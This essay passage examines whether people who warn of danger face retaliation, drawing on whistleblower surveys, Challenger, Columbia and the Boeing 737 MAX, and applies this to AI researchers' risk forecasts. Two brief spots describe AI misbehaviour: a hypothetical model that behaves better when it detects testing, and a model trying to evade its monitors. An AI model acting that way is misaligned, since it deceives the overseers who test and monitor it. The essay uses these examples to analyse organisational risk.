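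American government employees report less retaliation. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed random samples of federal employees for *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) and received over 40,000 replies in 2010. About a third of those who had reported wrongdoing and thought they had been identified perceived threats or reprisals, about the same share as in 1992. Federal employees have legal protection that most private employees lack. The board warns that it measured perceptions, which can be mistaken in either direction.

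Near and Miceli (1996), in *Whistle-Blowing*, asked whether it is a myth that most whistleblowers suffer retaliation, and argued that myths survive because scholars in different fields don't combine their findings. Much of the disagreement about how common retaliation is could come from sampling. Suppose 1,000 employees report a problem. Managers deal with 900 of the reports internally, and 30 percent of those employees suffer retaliation. The other 100 employees get no response and go to a regulator or a newspaper, and 70 percent of them suffer retaliation. Suppose also that 40 percent of the employees who suffer retaliation become publicly known, because they sue or talk to reporters, compared with 20 percent of the rest.

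| Group studied | People | Suffered retaliation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who reported a problem | 1,000 | 340 | 34% |
| Those who went outside the company | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Those who went outside and became publicly known | 34 | 28 | 82% |

With these invented numbers, a survey could find 34 percent and a study of famous frauds 82 percent in the same companies in the same year. The example assumes that people who report a problem in more places are more likely to suffer retaliation, which ECI's past research also found.

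Dyck and colleagues point out that selection can also work the other way, because the people with most to lose by speaking tend to stay silent. More than a third of the employees in their cases hid their names. Money seems to draw out some people who would otherwise stay silent. In healthcare, employees who expose fraud against the government can claim 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. Of the frauds that someone other than management brought to light, employees exposed 41 percent in healthcare and 14 percent in other industries.

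Neither figure translates directly to AI. *The Sound of Silence*, a review published by Canada's Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, quotes Near and Miceli's widely used definition of whistleblowing, which requires "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices". A researcher who gives a p(doom) of 30 percent isn't accusing anyone of such practices, which is also why AI whistleblower law rarely covers these forecasts. A researcher who tells her manager that a safety test is flawed resembles the survey respondents. The OpenAI researchers whose dismissals made the news are more like the people in the fraud study, and their cases reveal little about how often a quiet complaint ends badly.

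Dyck and colleagues also followed outsiders who exposed frauds. None of the journalists had a worse job a year later, compared with 12 percent of similar colleagues. But half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent when someone else outside the company's management exposed it. Readers reward journalists for a scoop, but auditors depend on the companies they expose for business. An evaluator that a laboratory can decline to invite back is in much the same position as the auditor.

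### Roger Boisjoly and *Challenger*

Engineers who predict an accident resemble alignment researchers more than people who report fraud do, because the engineers usually accuse their employer of a mistake rather than a crime. Roger Boisjoly was a specialist in seals at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between each rocket's segments. In a July 1985 memo, he warned Thiokol's head of engineering that people could die in a catastrophe if the company did not fix the joints.

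Freezing weather was forecast for *Challenger*'s planned launch on 28 January 1986. The evening before, Boisjoly and his colleagues told NASA in a conference call that cold would make the O-rings too stiff to seal properly. Thiokol recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest launch so far. NASA's managers objected strongly. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one of them told the head of engineering to think like a manager. When they returned, they recommended launching.

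Boisjoly later told the presidential commission investigating the accident that engineers at prelaunch reviews normally had to show that it was safe to launch, but that night they had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was not. NASA had asked him to quantify his concern, but he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base".

The records contained a better argument than the one the engineers made. They had discussed the flights with damaged rings, one of which had launched in warm weather, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. The commission looked at the undamaged flights as well. Rings had suffered damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 24 launches would all be among the seven with damage is

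C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626 ≈ 1 in 300

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k launches out of n. The result was a good reason to wait for a warmer day, but it didn't prove that *Challenger* would be lost, because damage isn't the same as failure. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

Morton Thiokol does not seem to have punished its engineer Roger Boisjoly for his 1985 memo warning about the booster joints or for arguing against the Challenger launch. His managers overruled him. His troubles began when he gave documents to the commission investigating the disaster and testified about the pre-launch call. Thiokol kept him away from NASA and sidelined him from the redesign of the joint, and colleagues shunned him. He went on sick leave later in 1986 and did not return. He eventually made a career of lecturing on engineering ethics, and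 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award in 1988.

His colleague Allan McDonald had refused to sign the launch recommendation and had also told the commission what happened. Thiokol demoted him, but after members of Congress threatened its contracts, the company reversed the demotion and put him in charge of redesigning the joint. Both men had been proved right, but that alone did not protect them. The company penalized them for disclosure and disloyalty rather than for pessimism.

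### Rodney Rocha and *Columbia*

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* about 82 seconds after launch. Rodney Rocha, a structural engineer at NASA, helped lead the team that assessed the damage. He thought it might be serious, though he didn't predict that the shuttle would be lost. He wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit so that the team could find out how bad the damage was.

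NASA's managers cancelled the effort to get pictures because they saw no established requirement for them. The team could not show that pictures were necessary without knowing how bad the damage was, and it needed the pictures to know that. The board that investigated the accident observed that engineers again had to prove the situation was unsafe, when NASA would normally have required proof that it was safe.

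Rocha drafted an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to colleagues but never sent it to the managers, and later explained that he was too far below them in the organisation. *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

Rocha kept his job, while NASA moved managers to other posts. He had censored himself by not sending the email, so we can't know whether sending it would have hurt him. A study of retaliation at NASA would have missed him because nobody retaliated. A laboratory could also have no record of retaliation and still fail to hear this kind of warning.

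### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer had asked colleagues in an email whether the aircraft was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor of this kind. A US House committee later published the question. The engineer's name does not seem to be public, so outsiders can't find out how asking the question affected his or her career.

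Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In 2012 one of the company's own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic, but Boeing kept the assumption. Anyone who doubted the design therefore had to overcome a favourable assumption about pilots that the company already had evidence against.

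Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, gave a more general warning. In June 2018 he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft, and recommended stopping production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. Boeing kept the line running, and he retired early that August. After the crashes he testified to Congress and became a prominent safety campaigner. Investigators concentrated on the design of MCAS, but he believes that production faults also contributed, so the crashes did not settle whether his forecast was right.

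In 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees who certified its aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Of those who replied, 39 percent perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House committee.

A forecast of disaster can also fail to prevent it even when nobody penalizes the forecaster. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime of some 45 years, or one every three years on average. The analysts had quantified the danger, as NASA had asked Boisjoly to do, and they worked for the regulator, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months later.

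### How danger becomes routine

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had begun her research expecting to find that they had broken them to keep to a schedule. Her account explains how an organisation can ignore a danger for years without punishing anyone who mentions it.

The joint's designers had expected that hot gas would not damage the O-rings. Engineers found damage after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They investigated, decided that the ring had plenty of material to spare, and formally accepted the risk. The next flights went well, which seemed to confirm their judgement. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, not with the original expectation of none. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Boisjoly and his colleagues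 took part in it, since Thiokol's engineers had helped to justify earlier flights.

By January 1986, everyone involved had years of paperwork describing the damage as acceptable. NASA engineers were expected to support their arguments with numbers, as were contractors, but Boisjoly had mainly photographs of soot and his judgement as an engineer. In Vaughan's view, the managers rejected his argument because it fell short of the standards they applied to every technical argument, so they didn't need to think he was disloyal or a pessimist to reject it.

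Charles Perrow, a sociologist who also studied accidents, objected that Vaughan had substituted culture for power. He thought managers with a schedule to keep had overruled engineers who knew better. The conference call supports his view. NASA was Thiokol's main customer for the boosters, its managers were openly displeased, and Thiokol's managers reversed their engineers' recommendation without any new data. Vaughan's explanation seems better for the five years before the call, when nobody had to overrule the engineers because they mostly agreed. The *Columbia* investigators adopted much of her account, but she worked with them on their report, so the report doesn't independently confirm it.

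Something similar could happen at an AI company. Suppose testers find that a model behaves better when it seems to detect that it is being tested. Reviewers judge the effect small and release the model, and nothing bad happens. The effect is stronger in the next model, but the reviewers ask only whether it is much worse than last time. By the fifth model, a researcher who calls the effect dangerous is contradicting four written decisions, some of which she may have signed. Her colleagues can listen politely, reject her argument and keep her on the team. This differs from organisational silence, in which staff have stopped raising the problem.

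### Caution among climate scientists

Scientists may also understate a danger because of their own standards. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) compared earlier projections of global warming's effects with what later happened, and argued that scientists had more often been too cautious than too alarming. It called this "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to the scientific values of restraint and scepticism, which lead scientists to hold dramatic results to a higher standard than dull ones. Public accusations of alarmism add to the pressure to understate.

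Sea level is one of their main examples. In 2001 the central projection of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, was less than 2 millimetres of rise a year from 1990. Satellites measured about 3.3 millimetres. The panel's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but this range left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because scientists could not yet model it reliably. The report stated the omission, but people who saw only the range could easily have taken it for the full risk. As with Boisjoly's O-rings, experts couldn't quantify the danger, and it had little influence on the result.

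The pattern isn't universal. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected faster warming than occurred, and its 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. A projection can also turn out too low because the science was incomplete, even if no one softened it. To show bias, we would want private estimates from the same scientists at the same time, which are as scarce for climate as for AI.

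If alignment researchers have similar habits, their published forecasts will tend to be too low even if no one is ever penalized. But their habits may differ. Climate scientists usually give ranges based on physical models, and a colleague can object that a figure goes beyond the model. A p(doom) isn't based on such a model, so a researcher who leans towards drama faces less restraint.

### Forecasts that come due

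Boisjoly warned about a particular joint at a particular temperature, and the launch tested his warning within a day. Rocha's concern about the wing was tested in less than two weeks, and the question about the 737 MAX's sensor in under three years. In each case investigators could establish the cause from wreckage, flight data and emails. They could then say that the person had been right for the right reason, which matters because a vague pessimist will sometimes be right by luck.

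Hong and Kubik also relied on forecasts that could be checked against outcomes. Because they knew how accurate every analyst had been, they could separate a reward for optimism from a reward for skill. Nobody can do this for forecasts of extinction. If a laboratory promotes a researcher with a p(doom) of 2 percent over one with a p(doom) of 40 percent, its managers can say that the first has better judgement, and no record exists to test that claim.

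Extinction would also leave no one to restore the career of a researcher who had forecast it. The *Challenger* disaster helped to restore McDonald's career only because Congress survived the accident, understood its cause and could put pressure on his employer. A lesser AI disaster might partly vindicate a pessimist, though people could still argue, as they do about Pierson, over whether it was the disaster the pessimist had predicted.

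A researcher can make narrower forecasts alongside the large one. She might predict that a particular safety test will miss a model's attempts to evade its monitors, and colleagues could check that within weeks. If she is right, they have good reason to trust her about the next test, but they would still have to judge her 40 percent forecast by the reasoning behind it.
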